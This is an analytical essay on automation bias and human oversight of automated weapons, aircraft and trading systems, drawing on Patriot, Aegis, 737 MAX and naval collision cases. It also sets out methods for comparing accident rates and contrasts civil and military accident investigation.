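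People who know an automated system well can still become inattentive when using it. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot in 2016 and admitted in an email that he had driven past exits because he was absorbed in messages and calls.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output when other available evidence contradicts it. It can lead a person to fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission) or to follow wrong advice (an error of commission).

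In a 1999 experiment, the American psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether people with a computer aid would miss events it failed to mention and follow its wrong recommendations. Students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with the aid and some without. They knew that the instruments were always right and that the aid could be wrong. Students with the aid missed about 41 per cent of the events it failed to mention, while those without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, most students took it, although the instruments showed that it was wrong. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also found both kinds of error among professional pilots in a simulator.

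Later reviews found that people make more of these errors with an aid that is consistently highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Bainbridge's argument would predict this, because people have little reason to check an aid that is nearly always right.

Few of these experiments involved soldiers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, an adviser then gave a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either an algorithm or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly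 tested or still in testing.

The cadets changed their answers about 40 per cent less often than the public. (The rates are 14 and 23 per cent in the article's tables but 6.5 and 11.6 per cent in its text, a similar ratio.) The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change an answer when the adviser was thoroughly tested as when it was still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and that military education may be the reason, though they say they cannot prove this.

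Skill at the task is a simpler explanation for at least part of the difference. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the public only 52 per cent, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice. The cadets' attention to how well the adviser had been tested is better evidence of sound judgement, because skill alone does not obviously explain it. But the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more familiar. Nobody in either group was tired, frightened or under attack, so the experiment cannot show how an air-defence crew would behave after weeks of war. It does give some reason to doubt that soldiers are unusually prone to automation bias.

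### What Hawley found in the Patriot crews

John Hawley, the Army psychologist who studied the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, had worked on the system since the late 1970s. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked him how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people are very poor at this kind of supervision and that expecting them to do it reliably is often unreasonable.

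Patriot fires only if an operator approves in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An engineer at the contractor told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft also fly and a wrong identification is far more likely. Hawley says the automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement once it had begun.

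In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) traced the shootdowns to a series of earlier decisions. Designers automated what they could and paid little attention to whether people could do the rest. The Army did not teach crews about the misclassifications that tests had revealed. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army cut training and put less experienced soldiers in key positions. It drilled crews in fixed routines and taught them to trust the system without question. Hawley concluded that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automatic, whatever mode it is set to.

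His account of the F/A-18 shootdown shows how such a crew can lose control without noticing. After Patriot had shot down the British Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that the system could not fire until someone had taken a second look. When a false missile track appeared, the officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley believes that the interceptor, finding no missile where the radar had sent it, locked on to the F/A-18 instead. The standby safeguard failed because the officer did not know, or forgot, how it worked with the automatic mode.

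Hawley has a personal stake, because he warned against the automatic mode in a 1992 paper and the Army ignored him. Some of his evidence also comes from classified inquiries that outsiders cannot read. But his general picture is well supported. The British board of inquiry criticised the crews' training too, and the Defense Science Board found that the Army had taught operators to trust the system. He is less convincing when he calls the shootdowns "normal accidents" in Perrow's sense, since by his own account the Army could have trained its crews better.

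The Patriot record lacks the same denominator as the human-error statistic. Two of the 11 Patriot engagements in 2003 hit friendly aircraft, an 18 per cent rate that alarmed Vane. Against the 41,000 coalition sorties, the rate was about one in 20,000. Neither figure includes times when a crew saw a false missile track and rightly held fire. Airlines put observers on normal flights, but no similar count of Patriot crews' decisions appears to be public.

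After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, and they fired no more missiles in that war. The Army later added checks on engagement decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not made training much longer, that soldiers still left these jobs before they became proficient, and that the same kinds of error still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

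### Army Patriot and Navy Aegis

If training and doctrine matter as much as Hawley says, two services with similar machines should make different mistakes. The 2024 report by Kahn and colleagues compares two such machines, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, which offer nearly the same choices.

| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a contact | By hand or automatically | By hand or automatically |
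| Firing with approval | System ranks threats and an operator fires | System flags threats and an operator fires |
| Firing without approval | Yes, unless an operator stops it | Yes, unless an operator stops it |
| Official preference | Automatic mode by default (2002 guidance) | Decisions by people |
| Training | Fixed drills and trust in the system | Several sailors check each contact and expect equipment to fail |

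The errors differed as expected under this account. Patriot crews in 2003 accepted false labels from their system, whereas the crew of the Vincennes in 1988 believed an aircraft was descending even though Aegis correctly showed it climbing. Kahn and colleagues are right that people, not the computer, made the decisive mistake. But they go too far in saying that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian, because Fogarty's inquiry credited it only with tracking the climb accurately.

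Showing that either approach is safer is much harder. The Navy's preference for human judgement did not stop the Gettysburg's crew from deciding that an "unknown" contact was a missile. Its doctrine does not always encourage caution either. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that friend-or-foe equipment may be faulty, but tells sailors who are short of time and have no correct reply to assume the contact is an enemy. The manual appeared three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it is weak evidence of how the Navy trained that crew.

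The machines differed in more than their modes. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were so broad that a descending jet could meet them, and its radars could create tracks of missiles that did not exist. The two services also had different jobs. A Patriot crew has very little time to respond to a ballistic missile, which is a sound reason to prefer automatic fire when many missiles are incoming. Training and doctrine explain better than the machines do why Patriot crews believed false labels and the Vincennes's crew disbelieved good data, but the false labels themselves came from faults in Patriot's software.

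### Who caught what

The table sorts the main cases by what the operators did. Operators "introduced" an error if they, not the machine, made the decisive mistake. The table also includes Air France 447 and a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 that suddenly went out of control near Perth in August 2005, when software used data from a sensor already known to be faulty. The 777's crew had no checklist for this and recovered through their knowledge and skill. The table omits Lohatla and Kuwait, because the role of automation there is doubtful, and the flash crash, because no single operator was in charge of the market.

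| | Military | Civilian |
|---|---|---|
| **Caught** | False nuclear warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983 | Malaysia Airlines 777, 2005; Lion Air, 28 October 2018 |
| **Missed** | Patriot and the Tornado, 2003; Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003 | Uber in Tempe, 2018; Lion Air 610, 2018; Ethiopian 302, 2019 |
| **Introduced** | Vincennes, 1988; McCain, 2017; Gettysburg, 2024 | Air France 447, 2009; Knight Capital, 2012; Citigroup, 2022 |
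| **Could not have caught** | Dhahran, 1991 | Cruise in San Francisco, 2023 |

Some of these placements are debatable. The Gettysburg's crew also missed a fault in their equipment, and the Tornado's attackers had so little information that they arguably had no real chance. The totals cannot show how often operators succeed, but the two columns are very similar, and neither soldiers nor civilians stand out as the better safeguard.

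Three differences in the operators' circumstances best explain whether they caught or caused the errors: how much time they had, whether they could see evidence from outside the faulty system, and whether they could reject its output.

| Case | Time | Independent evidence | Power to reject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US false warnings, 1979 and 1980 | Minutes | Direct sensor data | Yes | Caught |
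| Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | Minutes | The other pilot's instruments | Yes, with the cutout switches | Caught |
| Lion Air 610 | Minutes | The other pilot's instruments | Yes, but the crew never used the switches | Missed |
| Tornado, 2003 | About one minute | None | Yes, but training favoured trust | Missed |
| Uber in Tempe | Less than six seconds | The road ahead | Yes | Missed |
| Vincennes | About seven minutes | Correct altitude on the consoles | Yes | Introduced |
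| Knight Capital | 45 minutes | Emails and a growing position | No procedure for disconnecting | Introduced, then made worse |
| Dhahran | Days of running time | None on the crew's screens | Yes, by restarting | Could not have caught |

The American officers who handled the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980 had time, independent evidence and an agreed way to overrule the system. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little time and no independent evidence. Knight Capital's staff had plenty of both but no agreed way to switch off the router. Petrov is a partial exception, since he judged correctly with little independent evidence.

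Operators with these advantages can catch an error, but they do not always do so. The Vincennes's crew had all three and still believed an attack was under way. The two Lion Air crews faced the same fault in the same aircraft with the same switches, and only one found the remedy. The cases are few and were chosen after their outcomes were known, so nobody can say how much each advantage helps. Still, a crew with no independent evidence can check the machine only against its own output, and training cannot supply information that the displays leave out.

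The power to reject an automated decision also lets people override a machine that is right. Airbus and Boeing have long disagreed about how much of this power pilots should have. Airbus normally prevents pilots from taking an aircraft beyond safe limits, while Boeing warns them but lets them go further. Kahn and colleagues point out that both makers have very good safety records. After an Airbus lost both engines to birds in January 2009 and its captain landed on the Hudson River in New York, the NTSB credited the automatic limits with helping him. MCAS departed from Boeing's usual approach because it repeatedly worked against the pilots' commands.

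## How to compare accident rates when exposure and disclosure differ

The claim that Airbus and Boeing have very good safety records means that their aircraft have few accidents for the amount they fly. Comparing armed forces and civilian industries in the same way takes four steps: define which events count, choose a measure of exposure to divide by, calculate an interval showing how much chance could have affected the result, and correct for undisclosed events.

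### The Patriot rates of 2003

Hawley's 18 per cent rate for Patriot in 2003 is based on two friendly aircraft shot down in 11 engagements. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), a short article about a *60 Minutes* television report, states that Patriot attacked friendly targets three of the 12 times it was used, or 25 per cent.

The extra event is almost certainly the American F-16 that destroyed a Patriot radar. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, the battery had locked on in preparation for firing, but the pilot fired first. The event belongs in a count of friendly-fire incidents, and the Defense Science Board included it. But the battery never launched a missile. If locking on counts as an attack, the total should include every other lock-on too, and no such total appears to be public. Two in 11 is the better figure because it applies one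 definition, a missile launch, to every event.

The choice of exposure measure matters even more. Major General Stanley Green, who then commanded the Army's air-defence centre, preferred to count sorties. In Stars and Stripes' *Army stands behind Patriot missile system as critics question its value*, he said that coalition aircraft had flown more than 15,800 sorties over Iraq by mid-April, so even two shootdowns would mean that 99.8 per cent of sorties had escaped attack by their own side. The correct figure for two in 15,800 is 99.99 per cent. His successor, Vane, was alarmed by the rate per engagement.

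A count of two leaves a lot of room for chance, whichever measure of exposure one chooses. An exact 95 per cent interval shows how much by excluding only the true rates that would make the observed count very surprising. If wars like this one produced 7.2 such shootdowns on average, two or fewer would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time, so 7.2 is the upper limit. If the average were 0.24, two or more would be equally rare, so 0.24 is the lower limit. Dividing both limits by the 41,000 coalition sorties gives the limits for the rate per sortie. The same reasoning applies to the 11 engagements, but the calculation uses the binomial distribution because the number of friendly targets cannot exceed 11.

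| What someone might want to know | Exposure | Rate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a Patriot fired, how often was the target friendly? | 11 engagements | 18 per cent | 2 to 52 per cent |
| How often did a Patriot shoot down a coalition sortie? | 41,000 sorties | 5 per 100,000 | 0.6 to 18 per 100,000 |
| How often did a battery shoot down a friendly aircraft it could have seen? | 2.46 million possible sightings | 0.8 per million | 0.1 to 2.9 per million |

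The last row multiplies the 41,000 sorties by the 60 Patriot batteries in the war. The result is rough, since no battery could see every sortie, but it follows the Defense Science Board, which put the possible sightings "in the millions." The board pointed out that with that many sightings, even a very unlikely failure could cause a shootdown.

All three rates are correct, but they suit different purposes. The rate per engagement is a poor measure of how careful Patriot crews were, because it depends on how many missiles the enemy launches. If crews had engaged 90 Iraqi missiles instead of nine and still shot down two friendly aircraft, the rate would have fallen to about 2 per cent without any improvement in the system. The rate per sortie measures the danger to a pilot and is closest to how airlines measure risk. It is probably too low, because the batteries were barred from firing after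 the second shootdown, about two weeks into the war. If coalition aircraft flew equally often throughout the 30 days, fewer than half of their sorties took place while the batteries were free to fire, and the rate for those sorties was about 10 per 100,000.

### The 737 MAX rates

Boeing delivered 74 of its 737 MAX aircraft in 2017, 256 in 2018 and nearly 60 more before regulators grounded the fleet in March 2019. Together they spent roughly 100,000 days in service. Assuming each aircraft made four flights a day, the fleet made about 400,000 flights. Two crashes give a rate of 5 per million flights, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 18. At three or five flights a day, the rate would be 6.7 or 4 per million, a small difference compared with the width of the interval.

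The two 737 MAX crashes were still enough to show that something was wrong. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or 0.17 per million. Even the lower limit for the 737 MAX's rate is more than three times that.

This comparison is slightly unfair to Boeing, because nobody would have calculated the rate if the first aircraft had not crashed. A stricter test excludes the Lion Air crash and counts flights from the next day. The fleet made roughly 160,000 flights between then and the Ethiopian crash. At an ordinary rate of 0.2 fatal accidents per million flights, the chance of at least one was about 3 per cent. Even someone who knew nothing about MCAS could therefore have judged that bad luck was a possible but unlikely explanation.

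As with Patriot, the accident rate is very different when measured against another exposure. Three crews are publicly known to have faced MCAS acting on a false sensor reading, and two of them crashed, a rate of 67 per cent with an interval of 9 to 99 per cent. Even the lower limit is far above the 1 per cent that the FAA had assumed, though the FAA's figure was for crews who had received the emergency directive.

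Per flight, a friendly aircraft over Iraq was about ten times as likely to be shot down by a Patriot (5 per 100,000) as a 737 MAX was to crash (5 per million). But there were only two events on each side, so the interval for that ratio runs from 0.7 to about 135. The data are compatible with anything from a slightly lower risk from Patriot to a risk more than a hundred times higher. Reporting only the two rates would hide this uncertainty.

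Even when no accidents happen in a given number of flights, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the accident rate is about three divided by that number. Showing that the redesigned 737 MAX has a rate below 5 MCAS crashes per million flights therefore takes about 600,000 flights without such a crash. A fleet of 400 aircraft, each making four flights a day, would complete that many in just over a year. A weapon that fires 11 times in a war could make no mistakes in several wars and still have a high error rate.

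### Military mishaps and airline accidents

US military aviation has larger counts, which narrow the intervals. A Class A mishap, the most serious category, involves a death, a permanent total disability, a destroyed aircraft or at least 2.5 million dollars of damage. US Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) obtained the mishap rates from the Pentagon and published them in a letter to the defense secretary.

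| Fiscal year | All services, per 100,000 flight hours | Marine Corps |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.30 | 1.33 |
| 2021 | 1.08 | 0.41 |
| 2022 | 1.64 | 3.51 |
| 2023 | 1.48 | 2.89 |
| 2024, to 31 July | 2.02 | 3.91 |

Warren was arguing for a law that would give Congress more information about accidents, and in the letter she stressed the increase since 2020, which was 55 per cent for all services and 194 per cent for the Marines. Such figures depend heavily on the starting year. Measured from 2021, the Marine Corps rate rose by more than 850 per cent, but its 2021 rate probably reflects a single mishap.

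The increase for all services is better supported. Together with the annual rates, the 222 Class A mishaps in the whole period imply about 3.1 million flight hours a year, and therefore roughly 40 mishaps in 2020 and 52 in the first ten months of fiscal 2024. On those counts, the 2024 rate was between 1.03 and 2.4 times the 2020 rate, so the risk probably rose, although the range barely excludes no increase.

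According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents*, Class A mishaps then fell from 54 in all of 2024, the most since 2018, to 39 in 2025, the fewest since 2021. If the services flew as many hours as before, 39 mishaps would put the rate back at about 1.3. The drop could also be luck, since two years with the same underlying risk would differ by at least that much about one time in seven. The magazine gives 2026 figures only for the Air Force, which had 11 mishaps by late May, its lowest rate of the decade so far.

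IATA reported 1.13 airline accidents per million flights in 2024. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, reported 2.56 for the same year, mainly because it also counts accidents that seriously injure someone without damaging the aircraft, as severe turbulence can. If an average flight lasts two and a half hours, these rates are about 0.05 and 0.10 per 100,000 flight hours. The military rate for 2024 was therefore 20 to 45 times higher.

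That ratio is weak evidence about oversight, because the two kinds of flying differ. Military crews fly low, at night and in formation, refuel in the air and land on ships, while airliners fly between prepared runways under air traffic control. The comparison also depends on the unit, because most airline accidents happen near take-off or landing. A rate per hour therefore makes long flights look safer, whereas a military trainee may practise several landings in an hour.

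The military and civilian records also count different events. A bird strike that wrecks a fighter's engine can easily cause $2.5 million in damage, enough for a Class A mishap. International civil rules do not count damage confined to one engine as an accident if nobody is seriously hurt. The military threshold is also fixed in dollars, so inflation can turn the same damage into a Class A mishap. A repair that cost $2.1 million in 2020 would have cost more than $2.5 million in 2024 if its price rose with consumer prices. Inflation may therefore explain some of the increase since 2020. The services lost 89 aircraft in the period Warren's data covers, and counting only those losses would cut the average rate from about 1.5 per 100,000 hours to about 0.6.

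Even two military accident rates may not cover the same events. Warren's table includes accidents on the ground, but the Air Force's official rate excludes them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The magazine also reports that the Air Force lost 14 aircraft in 2026, more than its 11 Class A mishaps. The mishap count probably excludes at least some losses in the war against Iran. It is unclear whether it includes the three F-15Es shot down over Kuwait, so a count of flying accidents may miss friendly fire altogether.

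A plain count also gives every event the same weight. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided over Washington, killing 67 people. The collision belongs in both the military and airline records, and in the military record it counts as one Class A mishap, just as an expensive engine repair would.

### No count of automation as a cause

Neither rate separates automation accidents from other accidents, which is a bigger problem for judging how well each sector supervises automation. Warren's table covers only crewed aircraft, so it omits drones, which are often the most automated aircraft the services fly. It also doesn't list the causes of accidents.

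The Pentagon could not easily have supplied detailed figures on the causes of mishaps. GAO's *Military Aviation Mishaps* (2018) found that the department grouped causes broadly as human, materiel or environmental. None of the services' safety centres was passing it data on human factors, although the department considered human factors the leading cause of mishaps. The centres also classified events differently. They had agreed to choose one of 20 standard types for each mishap, but the Army was still choosing up to three from its own list of 102.

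An automation accident could end up in any of the three groups. In January 2025 an F-35 fighter crashed at Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska after water in its hydraulic fluid froze. According to Warren's account of the Air Force investigation, the ice made the landing gear sensors indicate that the jet was on the ground while it was flying. The jet then became uncontrollable and the pilot ejected. Like the 737 MAX crashes, this was an automation accident in which software acted on a false reading. But an official could reasonably record it as a materiel failure because of the water, a human error because of the maintenance, or an environmental problem because of the cold.

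Civil statistics have a similar gap. IATA and ICAO group accidents mostly by what happened, such as a runway overrun or a loss of control, and a loss of control may or may not have begun with software. A researcher who wants an automation accident rate for either sector has to read the individual investigation reports and classify them. This biases the comparison, because the sector with fuller reports will appear to have more automation accidents.

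### Correcting for accidents that nobody disclosed

If a sector makes only some of its accidents public, the reported rate is too low. The correction is simple:

true rate = reported rate ÷ share disclosed

The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Reported accidents per 100,000 hours | Share disclosed | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed force | 2 | 40 per cent | 5.0 |
| Civilian industry | 3 | 90 per cent | 3.3 |

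The armed force's reported accident rate is two-thirds of the industry's, but its rate after correction for disclosure is 1.5 times the industry's. Because the reported rate is two-thirds of the industry's, the ranking reverses whenever the share of accidents the armed force discloses is less than two-thirds of the share the industry discloses. If the industry discloses 90 per cent of its accidents, the ranking reverses when the armed force discloses less than 60 per cent.

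The formula is hard to apply. The share of accidents disclosed usually depends on how serious they are, so a single figure for a whole sector can mislead. A figure such as 40 per cent is also normally a guess. If the true share could be anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent, the corrected rate could range from 2.5 to 10, even before allowing for chance.

Hidden events can also distort the exposure count, sometimes making a system look more dangerous than it was. The 67 per cent failure rate for 737 MAX crews may be too high for this reason. The one flight that recovered might never have drawn attention if the same aircraft had not crashed the next day. If seven other crews had recovered without anyone noticing the cause, the true failure rate would be 20 per cent.

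### When the share is unknown

Nobody knows what share of their automation accidents armed forces disclose. The reported rate is still a useful minimum if the reports are genuine, because counting undisclosed accidents could only raise it.

Another check is to calculate what share of its accidents a sector would have to leave undisclosed to change the conclusion. For airlines to have had as many accidents per hour as the US military in 2024, they would have had to disclose only 2 to 5 per cent of them, even if the military had disclosed everything. Airlines could not plausibly hide that many accidents that damaged airliners full of passengers. Undisclosed accidents therefore cannot explain the gap between the two rates, although differences in missions and definitions may explain nearly all of it. When reported rates are close, a much smaller difference in disclosure can change the conclusion.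 If one sector's reported rate is 20 per cent lower than another's, its true rate is higher if the share of accidents it discloses is less than four-fifths of the other's share.

It also helps to compare only events that are hard to hide. A force can keep a software fault secret for years, but a dead pilot or a destroyed aircraft is much harder to conceal, and a downed airliner is harder still. Deaths and lost aircraft are therefore safer to compare than near-misses, where a high count may only mean that people report them honestly. However, restricting the comparison this way leaves fewer events to count, which widens the uncertainty interval around each rate.

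Trends within one sector are informative if the share of accidents disclosed stays about the same, even if that share is unknown. A new reporting rule or threshold means that figures from before and after the change aren't directly comparable. The Class A threshold was $2 million when the GAO wrote its 2018 report, so a comparison between 2018 and 2024 must be adjusted for the change in threshold before it can show anything about safety.

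When two groups have compiled separate lists of accidents, researchers can use the overlap to estimate how many accidents both groups missed. Suppose investigators list 30 accidents, journalists list 20, and 12 are on both lists. The journalists found 12 of the investigators' 30, or 40 per cent. If they were equally good at finding the rest, their 20 accidents are 40 per cent of the total, so the total is 50. The two lists together contain 38, so about 12 are missing. The method works only if the lists are independent. Journalists often start from official reports, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low, and accidents that the armed forces have classified will usually be on neither list.

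All of these methods need some measure of exposure. Russia and Ukraine do not publish how many times their self-guiding drones have flown, how many hit the wrong target or how often an operator intervened. Even if we knew of a hundred accidents among those drones, the accident rate could be high or very low.

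## Who investigates accidents in civil aviation and in the armed forces

Counting automation accidents, or learning from them, depends on what investigators publish. After a civil air accident in the United States, an agency independent of both the airline and the regulator investigates and publishes its analysis. The armed services usually conduct two investigations of their own after a serious accident and withhold the more candid report from the public.

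### The civil system

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, sets the international rules for investigating civil aircraft accidents. The rules do not apply to military aircraft. The sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, though courts can apportion blame or liability in separate proceedings. The country where the accident happened leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, operated, designed or built the aircraft may send representatives. The lead country should publish a final report, within 12 months if possible. The rules also protect witness statements and cockpit recordings from release, unless the authorities decide that the benefit of releasing them outweighs the harm to future investigations.

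Congress made the NTSB fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975 so that it could criticise the department's agencies, including the FAA. The president nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may come from one party. The NTSB can subpoena evidence, and nobody can use its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Its independence has limits. Manufacturers and airlines help gather the evidence, though they take no part in the analysis, and in May 2025 President Trump dismissed member Alvin Brown before his term ended. The NTSB cannot order changes. It publishes recommendations and tracks the replies, and the FAA may refuse to act on them.

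Civil aviation also collects reports of errors that did no harm. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. Since 1976 pilots and controllers have been able to report such errors to NASA, which removes the names and has no power to punish anyone. If a pilot reports a violation within ten days, the FAA normally imposes no fine or suspension. This immunity does not cover accidents, crimes, deliberate violations or pilots with another violation in the previous five years.

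### The military's two inquiries

The Air Force calls its two inquiries the Safety Investigation Board and the Accident Investigation Board. The other services have similar arrangements under other names.

| | NTSB | Safety board | Accident board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | The president, with the Senate's consent | A senior commander in the same service | A senior commander in the same service |
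| Purpose | Prevention | Prevention | Facts for claims, lawsuits and discipline |
| Witness statements | Often public | Confidential if the board promised this | Usually public, with cuts |
| Analysis | Public | Privileged | A public opinion on the cause |

Safety privilege prevents confidential testimony and the safety board's analysis from being released to the public or used for discipline. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that the Air Force could withhold confidential statements requested under the Freedom of Information Act.

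The main argument for privilege is that it encourages candour. A mechanic who skipped a check has good reason to keep quiet if admitting it could lead to a court-martial, but the service needs to know before the next aircraft takes off. Manufacturers may also speak more freely about a defect if their words cannot be used in a lawsuit.

The drawback is that outsiders cannot check the board's reasoning or find out whether commanders followed its advice. In November 2023 an Air Force Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, crashed off Japan and killed eight airmen. Defense One's *Pentagon will cough up summaries of three years of safety investigations* compares the two inquiries into the crash. The public report attributed it to a broken gear. The safety board found that the break resembled seven earlier gear failures, going back to 2013, so a breakage that seemed isolated was in fact a known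 hazard. Copp (2024), in *Congress still waiting on Osprey crash, safety documents from Pentagon*, reported that six months after the crash lawmakers had not received the additional information they wanted about the gearboxes.

The need for witnesses to speak candidly justifies protecting their statements, but not necessarily the investigators' conclusions. Annex 13 protects the statements and calls for a public report, whereas the military privilege covers both statements and conclusions. Defenders of the privilege can reply that a detailed analysis often reveals who said what in a crew of three or four, and that it may show an enemy where a weapon is weak. These are good reasons to remove passages from a report, but much weaker reasons to withhold the whole analysis and every recommendation.

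### USS John S. McCain: two accounts of one collision

Civilian and military investigators seldom examine the same accident, but both examined the McCain collision in August 2017. The NTSB could investigate the Navy destroyer only because it had collided with a civilian ship.

Shortly before the collision, the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the speed at once, and ordered a second sailor to take over the speed at the next console. The crew accidentally transferred the steering as well. The system was in a backup mode that let one console take control without confirmation at the other. The rudder returned to center, the ship began to turn left, and the helmsman reported that he had lost steering. When the captain ordered the ship to slow down, the second sailor slowed only one of the two propeller shafts, because the touch-screen throttles were not linked.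 The uneven thrust tightened the turn. About three minutes after the transfer, the McCain was in the path of the tanker Alnic MC.

In autumn 2017, the Navy published a report on the collision and a wider review of its surface fleet. The NTSB's report followed in August 2019.

| | Navy, 2017 | NTSB, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Crew | Lost track of the situation after mistakes with the controls, and broke the rules for avoiding collisions | Lost track of the situation and did not follow the emergency procedure for lost steering (contributing factors) |
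| Training | Sailors on watch knew the steering system too poorly; some were on loan from a ship with different controls | Insufficient, because the Navy had not supervised the ship effectively (the probable cause) |
| Touch-screen controls | Not among the listed causes of the collision; the wider review criticised the Navy's approach to automation | The design made the crew's errors more likely, and the backup mode contributed |

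The two organisations hardly disagreed about the events. The Navy's report on the collision dealt mostly with the crew's mistakes, while the NTSB examined why the Navy had put them on the ship with those controls and that training. The Navy's wider review did discuss the design of such systems, so the Navy was not hiding the problem. But the collision report's list of causes included the crew's misuse of the controls and omitted that the controls were easy to misuse. The Navy also prosecuted the captain, who pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty in 2018. An NTSB investigation cannot lead directly to a prosecution or a dismissal.

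The Navy's method had a clear advantage in speed, since the Navy published its report in ten weeks and the NTSB took almost two years. The Navy's inquiries also led to repairs. Days after the NTSB's report appeared, the Navy said it would put physical throttles back on its destroyers. The admiral responsible attributed the decision to a survey of crews that followed the Navy's own review, so it is unclear how much the NTSB's investigation contributed. The Navy also knew in 2017 that the NTSB was examining the same evidence, which may have led it to report more frankly than usual.

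### The collision over Washington, January 2025

The NTSB also led the investigation of this collision, which killed 67 people near Reagan National Airport. Its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, presented the full analysis to Congress in her 2026 testimony (Homendy, in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*).

An Army Black Hawk was flying south along the Potomac on Helicopter Route 4, which passed under the approach to one of the airport's smaller runways. The controller told its crew that a regional jet was circling to land there, but the word "circling" did not reach them. The crew twice reported seeing the jet, but they were probably looking at a different aircraft, according to Military Times' *FAA, Army failures contributed to fatal DC air collision, report finds* (2026). Seventeen seconds before the collision, the controller told them to pass behind the jet, but someone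 in the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds and blocked most of the message. The crew probably also believed they were about 100 feet lower than they were, because of a known altimeter problem that the Army had not taught its pilots about.

The jet's automatic collision warning called out "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before impact. The next warning normally tells the pilots to climb or descend, but on a descending aircraft the system suppresses that instruction below 900 feet to avoid false alarms. When the NTSB simulated the flight with a newer system that could give the instruction down to 300 feet, the risk of a near-collision fell by more than 90 per cent. An alarm also sounded in the control tower, but it sounded often, and earlier research had estimated that 81 to 87 per cent of such alerts were a nuisance. These alarms worked as designed and did not put the aircraft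 on a collision course, so the case is a borderline automation accident. It is more useful as evidence of how a civilian regulator and an armed force handled warnings about the same danger.

The FAA had received many.

| Warning | What the FAA did |
|---|---|
| After a near-miss in 2013, tower controllers proposed moving or closing that part of Route 4 | Left it in place; members of the group recalled getting no explanation |
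| The controllers proposed marking danger spots on the helicopter chart | Refused, because "hotspots" referred to movements on the ground |
| Pilots filed 85 reports of close calls with helicopters near the airport from February 2020 to October 2024 | Did not identify the risk of a collision |
| Radar recorded 348 occasions from 2018 to February 2025 when a helicopter on Route 1 or 4 came within 500 feet of an airliner | Had not used the data to look for such events before the collision |
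| An automatic system flagged 874 risky events around the airport from June 2022 to May 2025 | Classified none as a near midair collision |
| The NTSB asked for wider use of cockpit traffic displays | Declined to add requirements in November 2024 |

The Army had far less information because, unlike many airlines, it had no programme for routinely analysing data from its helicopters' flight recorders. An Army official testified that flight data monitoring was required but not funded. Homendy testified that monitoring would probably have revealed that Army helicopters often flew above the maximum altitude on Route 4. The maximum was 200 feet, and even a helicopter that obeyed it might pass only 75 feet below a landing jet. Three Army pilots told investigators they had assumed that staying below the maximum kept them clear of airliners, but the FAA had never intended the route to provide that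 separation.

Army pilots hardly used their reporting systems either. The brigade's pilots filed no hazard reports in the year before the collision. Until shortly before the accident, the brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, and he could spend only half his time on flight safety. The Army also took no part in the programme through which the FAA and airlines share safety data.

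Army pilots told the NTSB that they felt comfortable raising concerns with their superiors, so fear did not cause the Army's failure. Some FAA staff did fear retaliation, and one safety specialist would not speak to investigators until she had retired. Yet the tower's controllers had filed 520 confidential reports in about twelve and a half years. This evidence does not refute the case for safety privilege, because reporting a near-miss is less risky than testifying about a fatal accident. But it suggests that a promise of protection achieves little unless people have an easy way to report and someone has time to read the reports.

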